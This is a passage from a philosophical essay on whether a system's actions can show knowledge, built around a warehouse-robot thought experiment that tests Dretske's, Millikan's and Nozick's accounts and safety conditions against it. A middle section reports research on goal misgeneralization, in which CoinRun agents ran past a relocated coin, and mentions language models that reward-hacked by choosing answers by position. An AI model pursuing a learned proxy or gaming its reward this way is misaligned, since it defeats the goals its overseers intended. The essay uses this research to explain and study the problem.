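An obvious objection is that natural selection did for the geese what learning did for the chicken. Dretske answered that selection explains why there are animals of a certain kind, but not why any one of them behaves as it does. In an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, a school admits only children who can read. The admissions policy explains why everyone in the classroom can read, but not how any particular child learned to.

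Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), argued that selection determines what an inherited state represents. On her view, the function of such a state is whatever earlier states of that kind did that helped them to spread. Geese have a state that triggers the pull because, often enough in the past, there was an egg outside the nest and the pull saved it. The state therefore represents a stray egg, and when a rounded stone triggers it, it misrepresents the stone as an egg. But Millikan did not think that such an animal must understand what it is doing. In a later book, which Keijzer quotes among the works that took the popular story at face value, she wrote that the wasp "seems not to understand the purpose of its own activity".

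According to a third view, the knowledge belongs to whoever or whatever fitted the reflex to the world, either a machine's designer or an animal's lineage.

How these views apply to the fixed robot depends on its history. Suppose first that an engineer read the loading rule and wired the robot to open door 3. The third view seems natural here. The engineer knew where the parcels would be, and the robot carries out the engineer's plan. On Dretske's account, nothing in the robot came to control its movement by indicating where the parcel was. On Millikan's account, the robot's setting can have content, but that content comes from the engineer's purpose.

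Now suppose that nobody involved knew the rule. A manufacturer made robots with all eight settings, the warehouse returned those that failed, and the manufacturer copied the rest. Millikan's account fits this case best, because the setting has spread as a result of parcels being behind door 3. The third view is less convincing without an engineer. One could say that the line of robots knows where the parcels are, but the line can use this information only to produce more robots that open door 3. The same problem arises for the goose's lineage.

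The robot might also have tried every door in its first week and then kept to door 3. This is learning, but it is still doubtful whether it meets Dretske's requirement of a state that indicates where the parcel is. The only candidate is the signal that starts the robot each morning, and that signal coincides with a parcel behind door 3 only because there is always one there.

A human employee who had learned the same thing would also go straight to door 3 without reading the code, and she would know where the parcel was. Doing the same thing every time therefore doesn't rule out knowledge. But unlike the robot, whose setting only sends it to door 3, the employee has a belief about the loading rule. She can tell a colleague about it, and she will drop it if she keeps finding nothing behind the door.

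An action-based definition can credit the robot with knowing at most the general fact that parcels go to door 3, and only if that fact helped to produce the setting. It cannot credit the robot with tracking the position of today's parcel, because the robot would do the same thing if someone left the parcel behind door 5 by mistake. This holds even though the robot could not easily have failed while everyone followed the loading rule.

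### Running past the coin

Training can produce a fixed reflex even when the trainers want something else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so they could not do well by memorizing a few routes. But in every level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

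When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level. It still handled the enemies and obstacles competently, so its behaviour was fixed only with respect to the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in new surroundings but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the experiment to explain how an AI model can learn the wrong thing from its training.

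The agent might have learned to look for the wall instead of just running right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. They also examined the critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward and guides the training. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. So the policy that the critic had helped to train ran past the place where the critic's estimates were highest.

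Agents became much better at getting the coin in the test levels when it was in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, and more variety helped further. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level later coped with coins in any position. Variety worked less well in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner. When they varied the position of the cheese within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

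Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may fail to correct an agent. Suppose total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and heading for the usual place is the best policy in all but a share α of the training levels. An agent that always heads there loses at most α on average. If training can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, it may stop at this one when α is no larger than ε. It need not stop there, however. In CoinRun, an agent that always ran right would have lost at most 2 per cent of the available reward when 2 per cent of the coins were in random places, and training still corrected it.

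Abdel Sadek and colleagues also studied training that searches for levels where the agent's regret is greatest, meaning that it falls furthest short of the best possible policy. An agent that ignores the cheese will then encounter more and more levels where the cheese is somewhere else. They proved that any policy within ε of the best by this standard is also within ε of the best average reward on every mix of the available levels. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind resisted the wrong goal better than standard training did, but not always.

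The reward also doesn't determine which feature of the training levels an agent will follow. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it mostly followed colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to fetch objects of particular colours and shapes, and found that shape tended to matter more than colour. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes language models that similarly learned to choose answers by position after training on multiple-choice questions where the right answer was always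 A.

### Whether the agent registered the coin

An agent that runs right will often hit a coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a new *CoinRun* agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50 per cent. The researchers think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid dangers. They also saw it jump repeatedly against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it. Their own method, which had the agent form two hypotheses about the goal and let a person choose between them, raised the figure to 71.70 per cent.

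The agent may have recognized the coin but ignored it, or it may have failed to register it. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found evidence for the second possibility. They trained two controllers to decide when a CoinRun agent should get help from an expert. One controller saw the game screen. It requested help 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other saw only the agent's internal representation of the screen. It requested help 6.1 per cent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 per cent when it was absent, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

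This evidence is indirect. Coins were often on ledges in the training levels, so the second controller could have done well by responding to ledges even if its input contained some trace of the coin. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin less often than expected if the coin had been invisible to it. A more direct test would be to train a separate program to read the coin's position from the agent's internal state.

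Whether the agent registers the coin matters for eliciting latent knowledge. If the agent registers the coin but runs past it, an honest reporter has something to reveal, even though that information never affects what the agent does. If training has left the coin out of the agent's internal state, even an honest reporter that relies on that state could not report the coin's location.

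## Sensitivity, or whether the action would change with the fact

The CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level wherever the coin was, and the fixed robot would open door 3 even if the parcel were behind door 5. A natural way to exclude such cases is to require that the system would have acted differently if the fact had been different. The philosopher Robert Nozick built a theory of knowledge around a similar requirement for beliefs, and it carries over to actions fairly easily.

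### Nozick's four conditions

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a shortened version of work he published in 1981, proposed that a person S knows a fact *p* if and only if:

1. *p* is true.
2. S believes that *p*.
3. If *p* were not true, S would not believe it.
4. If *p* were true, S would believe it.

Philosophers now usually call the third condition sensitivity and the fourth adherence. A belief that meets both tracks the truth, in Nozick's phrase.

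Sensitivity deals with a puzzle that Edmund Gettier raised in 1963. In Nozick's version, he has good evidence that a man in his office owns a Ford. The man doesn't, but a stranger in the office does. Nozick's belief that someone in the office owns a Ford is therefore true and well supported, but he would have believed it even if nobody there had owned one, so he does not know it.

Nozick takes "if *p* were not true" to cover only what would happen if *p* were false, rather than every conceivable situation in which *p* is false. One common way to spell this out is to consider the possible situations most like the actual one except that *p* is false. If a woman reading a newspaper weren't reading, she might be making coffee, and then she wouldn't believe that she was reading. A situation in which scientists stimulate her brain in a tank to give her the false experience of reading is too unlike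 the actual one to count, and if such situations did count, hardly anyone would know anything.

Whether a belief would change with the fact can depend on the believer's surroundings. A driver called Henry sees a barn and believes it is one. He knows this in ordinary countryside, but not in a region full of convincing papier-mâché barns. There, if the object were not a barn, it might well be one of the fakes, and he would still believe it was real.

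Nozick's adherence condition requires that S would still believe *p* in slightly different circumstances in which *p* was still true, so a true belief can fail it. In one of his cases, scientists make a man in a tank believe that he is in a tank. The tank is part of the cause of his belief, and he would not have the belief if he were somewhere else. But the scientists could just as easily have given him a different belief, so he fails adherence. Nozick used this case to argue that a fact can help cause a belief without the believer knowing that fact.

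### Four verdicts in the warehouse

Nozick also applied tracking to action. As Harvard University's *Nozick on Free Will and Tracking Value* (2019) explains, an action tracks what is right if the person would not do it if it were forbidden, and would do it if it were obligatory. He needed two different terms because someone who gives to one good charity might just as well have given to another. In the warehouse only one door is right, so the conditions are simpler:

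- Sensitivity: if the parcel were not behind door 3, the robot would not open door 3.
- Adherence: if the parcel were behind door 3 in slightly different circumstances, the robot would still open door 3.

Suppose the code is 4,571, the table robot has it in its list, and all four robots open door 3 and find the parcel. To test sensitivity, we imagine the parcel behind another door, with a code to match, and treat all 8,750 such codes as equally close to the actual situation. To test adherence, we keep the parcel behind door 3 but let the code be any of the 1,250 that leave a remainder of 3.

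The fixed robot fails sensitivity because it would certainly still open door 3 if a different door were correct. The computing robot passes because a different correct door would have meant a different code, and so a different remainder.

If the parcel had been behind another door, the guesser would have avoided door 3 with probability 7/8, even though it ignores the code. Strictly, it still fails the sensitivity condition, which Nozick counts as false if S *might* still have believed *p*. But that standard would also exclude a robot that misread one code in a million. If we use probabilities to allow for small chances of error, the guesser does well on sensitivity and badly only on adherence, since with the parcel still behind door 3 it would open that door with probability 1/8.

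The table robot has a stored entry for one code in ten. If the parcel were elsewhere, its chances would be:

P(avoids door 3) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 7/8 = 0.8875

P(finds the parcel) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.2125

| Robot | Avoids door 3 if the parcel is elsewhere | Opens door 3 if the parcel is still there | Finds the parcel if it is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Fixed robot | 0 | 1 | 0 |
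| Table robot | 0.8875 | 0.2125 | 0.2125 |
| Computing robot | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Stopping the old action is therefore much easier than succeeding. If the parcel were behind door 5, a robot could avoid door 3 and still choose any of six other wrong doors. Sensitivity has the same gap for beliefs, since it requires only that S would not believe *p* if *p* were false, not that S would believe whatever was true instead. An action-based definition needs a stronger condition, which only the computing robot meets: for every door *n*, the robot would open door *n* if the parcel were there.

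Even the computing robot's perfect score depends on how the parcel comes to be elsewhere. If someone prints the code after seeing where the parcel is, a different position means a different code. But if the code comes first and a loader carries the parcel to the matching door, the parcel could be elsewhere either because the code was different or because the loader took it to door 5 by mistake. After such a mistake, the code would still be 4,571, and the computing robot would still open door 3.

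Barrington, in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, turns this ambiguity into a counterexample. An official authorizes a nuclear attack that wipes out a country, and concludes that his friend Frank, who was there, is dead. Unknown to anyone, a person could have survived by standing on their head in tin foil, with a mouthful of tomato juice, humming the birthday song. A situation in which Frank happened to do this is closer to the actual one than a situation in which the whole country was spared, and in it the official would still believe that Frank was dead. His belief is therefore insensitive, though he surely knows that Frank is dead. By the same reasoning, the computing robot passes the sensitivity test only if a loader's mistake is a more remote possibility than a different code.

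### Holding the method fixed

Baumann's *Nozick's defense of closure* quotes a counterexample that Nozick found to his own first version of the sensitivity condition. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her that he was well, so she would still believe it. Yet she seems to know that he is well. Nozick responded by holding fixed the method by which she formed her belief. Whether she meets the condition now depends on what she would believe if her grandson were ill and she used the same method, looking at him. She would see that he was ill, so she meets it.

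For the table robot, the result depends on how we describe the method. If its method is "use the stored entry", we consider only the 875 stored codes for the other doors. The robot would open the right door every time, so it passes, as the computing robot does. If its method is "respond to the code", looking it up when it is stored and guessing when it isn't, its chance of finding the parcel is only 0.2125.

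An even narrower description of the method would be "use the entry for 4,571". With that method, the robot would open door 3 wherever the parcel was. Barrington similarly points out that if the grandmother's method is "watching him zip around", the imagined grandson has to zip around even when he is ill, and she will be fooled. Describing the method so narrowly fixes the evidence, so even the computing robot would fail.

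That rules out the narrowest description, but it doesn't decide between the other two. Baumann thinks the general problem of identifying someone's method probably has no solution, and that defenders and critics of Nozick can each choose the description that suits them. Perhaps the choice should depend on what we want to know. If we want to know whether today's action depended on today's parcel, we can reasonably look at the entry the robot used. Someone who must rely on the robot tomorrow, without knowing which codes it has stored, should judge it by how it responds to codes in general. The same choice arises for facts a neural network has memorized.

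### Where to mention the method

Even with an agreed description, it matters where the method appears in the condition. Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, compares two versions:

- In the "if" part: if *p* were false and S used method M, S would not believe *p*.
- In the "then" part: if *p* were false, S would not believe *p* by method M.

Both versions give the right result for the grandmother. But suppose her sight is too poor to tell her reliably whether someone is ill, so that she seems to be right about her grandson only by luck. With the method in the "if" part, she fails, as she should, because she would look at her sick grandson and think he was well. With the method in the "then" part, she passes automatically, because if he were ill, her family would tell her he was well and she would not be using her eyes at all. Adherence doesn't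 rule this case out, because when her grandson is well and she looks at him, she does believe he is well.

A table can pass undeservedly in the same way. Suppose someone filled the 1,000 entries at random, and the entry for 4,571 happens to be right. If the parcel were elsewhere, the code would probably not be in the table, and the robot would guess. The chance that it would use a stored entry and open door 3 is about 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.0125. So if we put the method in the "then" part, this worthless table scores almost 99 per cent. If we put it in the "if" part, the robot would have to use a stored entry, and it would find the parcel only about one time in eight.

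But putting the method in the "if" part rules out some ordinary knowledge based on past experience. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down a chute that has never failed, and a few moments later he believes that the bag is in the basement. Zhao argues that seeing the bag go down the chute is part of Ernie's method. If we hold that fixed, the bag can fail to be in the basement only by getting stuck, and then Ernie would still believe that it had arrived, so he fails the test. With the method in the "then" part, he passes, because the closest situations without a bag in the basement are ones where he was busy with something else or the chute was closed for maintenance. A robot that reads the code before the loader delivers the parcel is much like Ernie in this respect.

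Some defenders of sensitivity reply that Ernie knows only that the bag is very likely in the basement. Zhao finds this implausible, because people ordinarily take themselves to know that the sun will rise, not just that it probably will. He concludes that neither version handles every case, and that choosing whichever version gives the right answer each time would be ad hoc. Baumann, by contrast, suggests that the right place for the method may vary from case to case. That might suit a philosopher describing how people use the word "know", but it is a weakness in a test for machines, where there may be no agreed verdict to guide the choice.

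### Knowing what follows from what one knows

Most philosophers accept some version of closure, the principle that if people know one thing and correctly infer another from it, they know the second thing too. Sensitivity breaks this principle. Nozick knows that he is awake and sitting on a chair in Jerusalem, which implies that he is not floating in a tank near Alpha Centauri while someone feeds him the belief that he is in Jerusalem. If he weren't sitting on the chair, he would perhaps be standing nearby and would know it. But if he were in the tank, he would still believe that he wasn't. So sensitivity implies that he knows he is on the chair but doesn't know he is outside the tank.

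The reason is that we test different facts by imagining different situations. The computing robot's choice tracks the fact that the parcel is behind door 3. If the parcel is there, then nobody has put it behind door 5 and printed a misleading 4,571. But the robot's choice doesn't track this second fact, because the robot would still go to door 3 if someone had done that.

Nozick welcomed this result because it let him agree with sceptics that nobody can rule out the tank while rejecting their conclusion that nobody knows anything about the world. But it could be a problem for eliciting latent knowledge. In the SmartVault, a system might track whether the diamond is there, because the closest situation without a diamond is one with a visibly empty stand. It might still fail to track whether a thief has left a perfect fake. Overseers could not then assume that a system that knows the diamond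 is there also knows that the object on camera is not a fake.

Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure* describes a case by Saul Kripke that is especially awkward for Nozick's account. A region has many fake barns, but only real barns are red. A driver sees a red barn. If it weren't a red barn, it wouldn't look like one, so her belief that it is a red barn is sensitive. But if it weren't a barn, it might be a white fake, and she would still think it was a barn, so that belief is not sensitive. On Nozick's original conditions, she would know that it is a red barn without knowing that it is a barn.

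Holding the method fixed seems to help, because the driver infers that it is a barn from its being a red barn, and a white fake would not lead her to make that inference. The repaired theory preserves closure by saying that she knows both that it is a barn and that it is a red barn. Alspector-Kelly objects that she should count as knowing neither. People tend to say that a driver surrounded by fake barns doesn't know that she is looking at a real one, and a fact about paint that she is unaware of shouldn't change that.

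Baumann points out that Nozick had his own, narrower rule for inference. Someone who infers *q* from *p* gains knowledge of *q* only if, had *q* been false, they would not have believed *p* or would not have made the inference. The rule blocks the inference about the tank, because a man in the tank would still believe that he was on the chair. It also blocks the computing robot's inference from its own reading of the code that the code is not misleading. These results seem right, since neither the man nor the robot has checked anything that would reveal the deception.

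### Sensitive reasons

Another defence applies sensitivity to the reasons for a belief instead of the belief itself. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* (Adams, Barker and Clarke 2017) holds that S knows *p* if *p* is true and S believes it for reasons that would not exist if *p* were false. The grandmother's reason is that her grandson looks well to her. If he were ill, he wouldn't look well, so she meets the condition whatever her family would have told her.

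Adams and colleagues claim that their version also preserves closure. Jimmy sees a zebra at London Zoo and infers that it is not a zonkey, a cross between a zebra and a donkey. On their version, his reason for the conclusion is the fact that the animal is a zebra, which would not be a fact if it were a zonkey. So he knows that it is not a zonkey, even though he couldn't tell a zonkey from a zebra by sight. This looks too easy, and the philosopher Fred Dretske thought it obvious that nobody could learn in this way that a zebra was not a cleverly disguised mule. An action-based definition gives a further reason for doubt, because the inference would not help Jimmy do anything about a zonkey if he met one.

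The condition fits action better in another example from Adams and colleagues. Sophia buys a cheap car because she believes that she will lose a lottery, and she does lose. She believes this because the odds are heavily against her, which would have been just as true if she had held the winning ticket. She therefore doesn't know that she will lose, and Adams and colleagues conclude that she didn't buy the car *because* she would lose.

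In the warehouse, the code serves as a reason. The guesser and the fixed robot ignore it, so they have no reason that depends on the parcel. The computing robot and the table robot both respond to the code 4,571, which would be different if the parcel were elsewhere, so both pass. We can therefore judge the table robot without settling how broad its method is. But the robot with the randomly filled table also responds to 4,571, so it passes too, even though its reason leads it to the right door only by luck.

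Adams and colleagues accept something similar in people. In a case by Tristan Haze, a man believes his neighbour about tax law because he thinks the neighbour is a divine oracle. The neighbour is really a truthful tax lawyer, and the man would never trust a lawyer. They say the man knows what he has been told, because the neighbour would not have said it unless it was true, though they admit this knowledge is far from ideal.

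### Right by two mistakes

Barrington collects cases in which a foolish response tracks the truth. In one, a guest dislikes a doctor so much that she automatically rejects whatever he says. The doctor, who is jealous of her marriage, lies to her that antibiotics cure influenza, so she believes that they don't. If antibiotics did cure influenza, he would have said that they didn't, or said nothing. Her belief therefore meets both of Nozick's conditions, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

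In another case, a tourist in Australia believes that sharks have hooked fins and dolphins have straight ones. The reverse is normally true, but the government has secretly cut the fins of all the sharks and dolphins so that each kind looks like the other. The tourist sees a hooked fin and hurries out of the water, away from a real shark. He is in effect using a lookup table with two entries, both wrong in ordinary seas but correct in this one. Barrington concludes that tracking requires only a stable causal chain between fact and belief, however many mistakes that chain includes.

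Nozick could reply that he never required people to have good grounds for their beliefs. But the guest and the tourist still seem lucky, and we can locate the luck by testing the rule for sensitivity as well as the single belief. If the doctor were honest, the guest would still contradict him. If hooked fins belonged to dolphins, the tourist would still take them for sharks' fins. And if the warehouse had always used a different numbering, the randomly filled table would still have sent the robot to door 3, whereas a table copied from records of past deliveries would have had different entries.

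This addition also distinguishes Ramsey's two chickens. If the caterpillars had never been poisonous, the chicken with unpleasant memories of them would not have those memories and would eat the caterpillars, while the chicken with a random dislike of their colour would still avoid them. But, as with the thermostat and its designers, the imagined change must come early enough to affect how the rule arose. Sensitivity therefore depends on a system's history, which an observer may not be able to work out from its present behaviour. It is also hard to apply to rules of arithmetic, which could not have been false.

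One of Barrington's cases is less of a problem for an account based on action. A deaf man is frightened by nearby lightning and expects his cat, Whiskers, to be frightened too. Whiskers doesn't mind lightning but is terrified of thunder. Since the lightning that scares the man also brings the thunder, his belief that Whiskers will soon be scared tracks the truth. Barrington denies that it is knowledge, and notes that if the man wanted to spare the cat, he would draw the curtains, and the thunder would frighten Whiskers anyway. A defender of Nozick could blame this failure on the man's false belief about lightning and still count his true belief about Whiskers as knowledge. But an observer who judged only by the man's actions would see that he could predict the cat's fright but not prevent it.

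## Safety, or whether the action could easily have failed

Ernie, who dropped his rubbish down a reliable chute, fails the sensitivity test because he would still believe the bag was in the basement if it had got stuck. *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (Pritchard 2012) argues that we should tolerate an error like this when it is only a remote possibility. If the chute is sound, a great deal would have to be different for the bag to get stuck, so Ernie's belief could not easily have been false. If the bag only just missed a snag on the way down, his belief could easily have been false, and we are no longer tempted to say that he knew.

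A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Since the late 1990s, many epistemologists have preferred safety to sensitivity as a condition on knowledge.

### Versions of safety

Ernest Sosa got his version of safety by reversing the sensitivity condition, "if *p* were false, S would not believe that *p*", to "if S believed that *p*, *p* would be true". In *Beware of Safety*, Piller (2019) points out a problem with the usual test for this condition, which looks at the closest situation in which S believes that *p*. If S actually believes that *p*, that situation is the actual one, so every true belief would count as safe. Defenders of safety therefore require the belief to be true across a range of nearby situations.

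Piller quotes several definitions, which differ in how much they demand:

- For Sosa, *p* must be true in all nearby situations where S believes it on the same basis. (He later built his theory around success through competence instead.)
- In a 2009 version, Pritchard required S's belief to be true in most nearby situations where S forms a belief about the matter in the same way, and in all the very close ones.
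- For Williamson, if S knows *p* on some basis, then whenever S believes a similar proposition on a similar basis in a close case, that proposition is true.

Williamson thinks nobody could tell whether a belief was safe without already having some idea of what knowledge is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* therefore treats his account as a way to show the structure of knowledge. This makes the account hard to refute with examples, but also hard to use as a test for knowledge.

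An action is safe if the system also succeeds in nearby situations where it acts in the same way. "In the same way" could mean that the robot opens door 3 again, or that it uses the same method, whichever door that leads to. The second, broader reading seems better for the robots, because a robot whose method could easily have sent it to a wrong door was lucky to find the parcel.

### Why safety is not sensitivity turned round

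Sosa's condition and the sensitivity condition are contrapositives, like "if it's a robin, it's a bird" and "if it's not a bird, it's not a robin". In ordinary logic, contrapositives are always true or false together. With statements about what would have happened, it seems that one can be true while the other is false.

In *Modal Epistemology and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, Williamson gives the example of a person who believes that other people exist. Her belief is safe because it is true in every nearby situation where she holds it. But it is not sensitive, because if a disaster had left her the only person alive, she would desperately believe that there must be others somewhere. Sensitivity depends on what she would believe in the closest situation where the belief is false, however far away that is, while safety depends only on nearby situations.

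Williamson thinks the difference comes from an unnoticed change in which possibilities are relevant. On his view, "would" covers whichever possibilities are relevant in a conversation, and mentioning the disaster makes it relevant. Both statements are true before anyone mentions it and false afterwards, though the one about sensitivity is true at first only because she isn't alone in any relevant situation. If he is right, the choice between safety and sensitivity is in practice a choice about how remote the possibilities should be. This need not mean that the standards for "know" change from one conversation to another. Ask Zaar (2025) argues in *Does Safety Entail Context-Sensitivity?* that one can require safety for knowledge without accepting that they do.

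### The fixed robot passes

The robots' results depend on where the parcel could easily have been. If it could easily have been behind any door, all 10,000 codes are nearby. If the loading rule is so stable that the parcel is behind door 3 in every nearby case, only 1,250 codes are nearby. The table shows how often each robot's method would find the parcel in both cases, treating the nearby codes as equally likely.

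| Robot | Parcel could easily be behind any door | Parcel could easily be only behind door 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Fixed robot | 0.125 | 1 |
| Table robot | 0.2125 | 0.2125 |
| Computing robot | 1 | 1 |

The guesser fails in both cases. The fixed robot passes in its own warehouse, even though it failed the sensitivity test completely, because the parcel isn't behind another door in any nearby situation while the loading rule is stable. So safety doesn't exclude a fixed reflex in a stable environment.

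That is not obviously a mistake. The employee who has learned the loading rule knows where the parcel is. Sensitivity wrongly implies that she doesn't, because she would go to door 3 even if someone had left the parcel elsewhere. But safety gives the same result for the robot as for the employee, and would do so even if someone had chosen the robot's door at random.

3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology* recounts a similar example from the philosopher John Hawthorne. An optimist believes that the lion in front of him will not attack. Unknown to him, someone has glued it to the ground. There is no real danger that his belief is false, but he doesn't seem to know that he is safe. The glue protects him from error just as the loading rule protects a robot with a randomly chosen door.

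It is harder to say how stable the loading rule has to be. Suppose the loader misplaces one parcel in 10,000. This rate doesn't settle whether a mistake could easily have happened, as Pritchard shows with a lottery. Lottie's ticket has lost, and she believes this only because the odds against winning were so long. She doesn't know that it has lost, but she could learn this from a reliable newspaper, even though a misprint is more likely than a win. Pritchard explains this by how little would have had to be different for her ticket to win. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, also holds that safety depends on which possibilities are close and not on how probable they are. So if the loader almost picked up the wrong trolley this morning, the fixed robot was lucky, however rare such slips are. But if a conveyor belt leads only to door 3, a misplaced parcel may be a remote possibility.

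Hawthorne doubts that we can measure closeness by how similar two situations are. Tiny physical differences can have strange results, so even Ernie's bag may fail to reach the basement in some situations extremely similar to the actual one. If those situations count as close, very few beliefs about the future are safe. Dutant (2010), in *Two Notions Of Safety*, suggests that we may need two notions of closeness. Epistemologists usually assume the one that concerns what could in fact have happened, given the specific circumstances. The fixed robot passes by this standard if the loading rule is one of those circumstances.

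For the table robot, what matters is whether nearby situations contain codes it has not stored. If a share *s* of the nearby codes is in its list, it finds the parcel with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)/8. When the warehouse happens to be using only codes from the list, *s* is 1 and the robot acts safely. If 95 of 100 nearby codes are in the list, the probability is about 0.956. The robot then fails Sosa's version, which allows no nearby errors, but it can pass Pritchard's if none of the five missing codes is very close. A robot with large gaps in its list can therefore act safely, provided that it is unlikely to meet them. (If its method is only "use the stored entry", the gaps don't count at all, which is the problem of describing methods again.)

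The computing robot passes the safety test as long as the code matches the parcel's position in every nearby case. But if the loader could easily have put the parcel behind door 5 and left the code unchanged, the robot could easily have gone to the wrong door. It may still pass the sensitivity test if a case where the code changes with the parcel is closer than one where it doesn't. A careless loader can thus make the computing robot unsafe even though it is sensitive. The fixed robot in a stable warehouse is safe but insensitive.

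### Knowledge as truth in every possible run

Computer scientists who study networks of processors use a strict relative of safety that doesn't involve closeness at all. A run is a complete possible history of the network, and a system *R* is the set of all its possible runs. A processor's local state is the information that it may use when deciding what to do. By the definition in Moses (2016), *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, a processor *i* knows a fact φ at time *t* in run *r* if φ holds at every time in every run where the processor has the same local state:

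*K*ᵢφ holds at (*r*, *t*) if and only if φ holds at every (*r*′, *t*′) in *R* for which *r*′ᵢ(*t*′) = *r*ᵢ(*t*).

An agent does not know φ if there is a possible run, however rare, in which its local state is the same and φ is false.

In Moses's main example, four processors in a row each start with a number, and the first has to print the largest. Its own number is 75, and it receives a message that the second has 100. If it could have received this message even when the third had 150, it does not yet know that the largest number is 100. But if each processor waits for a number from its right-hand neighbour and then passes on the larger of that number and its own, the same message is enough for the first processor to know.

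A processor can also learn from not receiving a message. If the processors all start at once, messages take one step, and each processor forwards any number larger than those it has already sent, a larger number would reach the first processor within three steps. If none has arrived by then, the first processor knows that 100 is the largest. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022), which uses the same kind of definition, likewise allows a process's knowledge to depend on messages it does not receive.

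This definition leads to what Moses calls the Knowledge of Preconditions principle. If a system may take an action only when a certain fact holds, and it always obeys this rule, then it knows the fact whenever it acts. His example is a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. When it can't contact the rest of the bank, it has to turn Alice away even though she has plenty of money, because its local state would be the same if her account were empty.

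Suppose the machine's local state completely determines whether it pays, and it pays a customer without knowing that she has enough money. By the definition of knowledge, there is a possible situation in which the machine has the same local state but the customer does not have enough money. The machine pays in that situation too, and breaks the rule. So if such a machine never breaks the rule, it never pays without knowing that the customer has enough money. Moses calls actions that the local state determines "conscious", but he doesn't mean that the machine is aware of anything.

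This makes knowledge very easy for a fixed reflex to have, although it seems to be what an action-based definition of knowledge needs, since it derives knowledge from reliable success in a few steps. Suppose the parcel is behind door 3 in every possible run. The fixed robot then never opens door 3 without a parcel there, so it knows where the parcel is. It would know this even if it never moved, because the parcel is behind door 3 in every run where the robot's local state is the same. By the same reasoning, a broom in the corner of the warehouse also knows where the parcel is.

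Moses accepts results of this kind. He says that when the switch on a bedside lamp is off, the switch knows that the lamp is not lit. When the switch is on, it does not know that the lamp is lit if the lamp has burnt out in any possible run. He adds that people usually ascribe knowledge only to things that can act, but the definition does not require this.

Whether the robot knows where the parcel is therefore depends on which runs count as possible. If we add a single run in which the loader leaves the parcel behind door 5, the fixed robot no longer knows where the parcel is on any day, although nothing about the robot or its actual history has changed. Moses makes the same point with an example in which Alice sends Bob a message that arrives one step later. At that moment, she knows the message has arrived if messages always arrive in one step, but not if they can get lost, even though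 what actually happens is the same in both cases.

Engineers can specify which failures are possible in a network they have designed. Doing this for an animal is harder. Moses suggests that if a jellyfish never stings its own flesh, a cell that fires its sting must know that it is not stinging the jellyfish's body, and that the jellyfish must have some mechanism for telling friend from foe. But his theorem doesn't imply that such a mechanism exists. A jellyfish with tentacles too short to reach its body would never sting itself in any possible run, even without that mechanism.

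The definition also ignores the work needed to use information. Suppose every code matches its parcel, and the table robot reads 4,572, which is not in its list. In every possible run with this code the parcel is behind door 4, so by this definition the robot knows where it is. But the robot picks a door at random and has a 7 in 8 chance of being wrong. Moses allows for this when he says agents may need to establish explicitly whether they know something. His theorem shows that a system that reliably obeys a rule has the relevant knowledge, but not that a system with this knowledge will succeed.

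### Temp and the hidden helper

Pritchard himself thinks that safety is not enough for knowledge. In his best-known example, a man called Temp forms his beliefs about the temperature of a room by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and its reading moves up and down at random, but whenever Temp looks at it, a helper hidden in the room adjusts the heating so that the temperature matches the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true and could not easily have been false. Still, he does not seem to know the temperature, because the temperature is being changed to match the reading, when the reading should depend on the temperature.

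The guesser could also have a helper who watches which door it is about to open and quickly carries the parcel there. The guesser would then succeed every day, and would have succeeded whichever door it had picked.

Pritchard concludes that no condition of this kind can exclude Temp. Such conditions require beliefs and facts to match across a range of situations, but do not specify why the two match. He therefore adds that knowledge must come from the person's own cognitive abilities. In 2005 he had tried to analyse knowledge using safety alone, as Carter explains in *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*.

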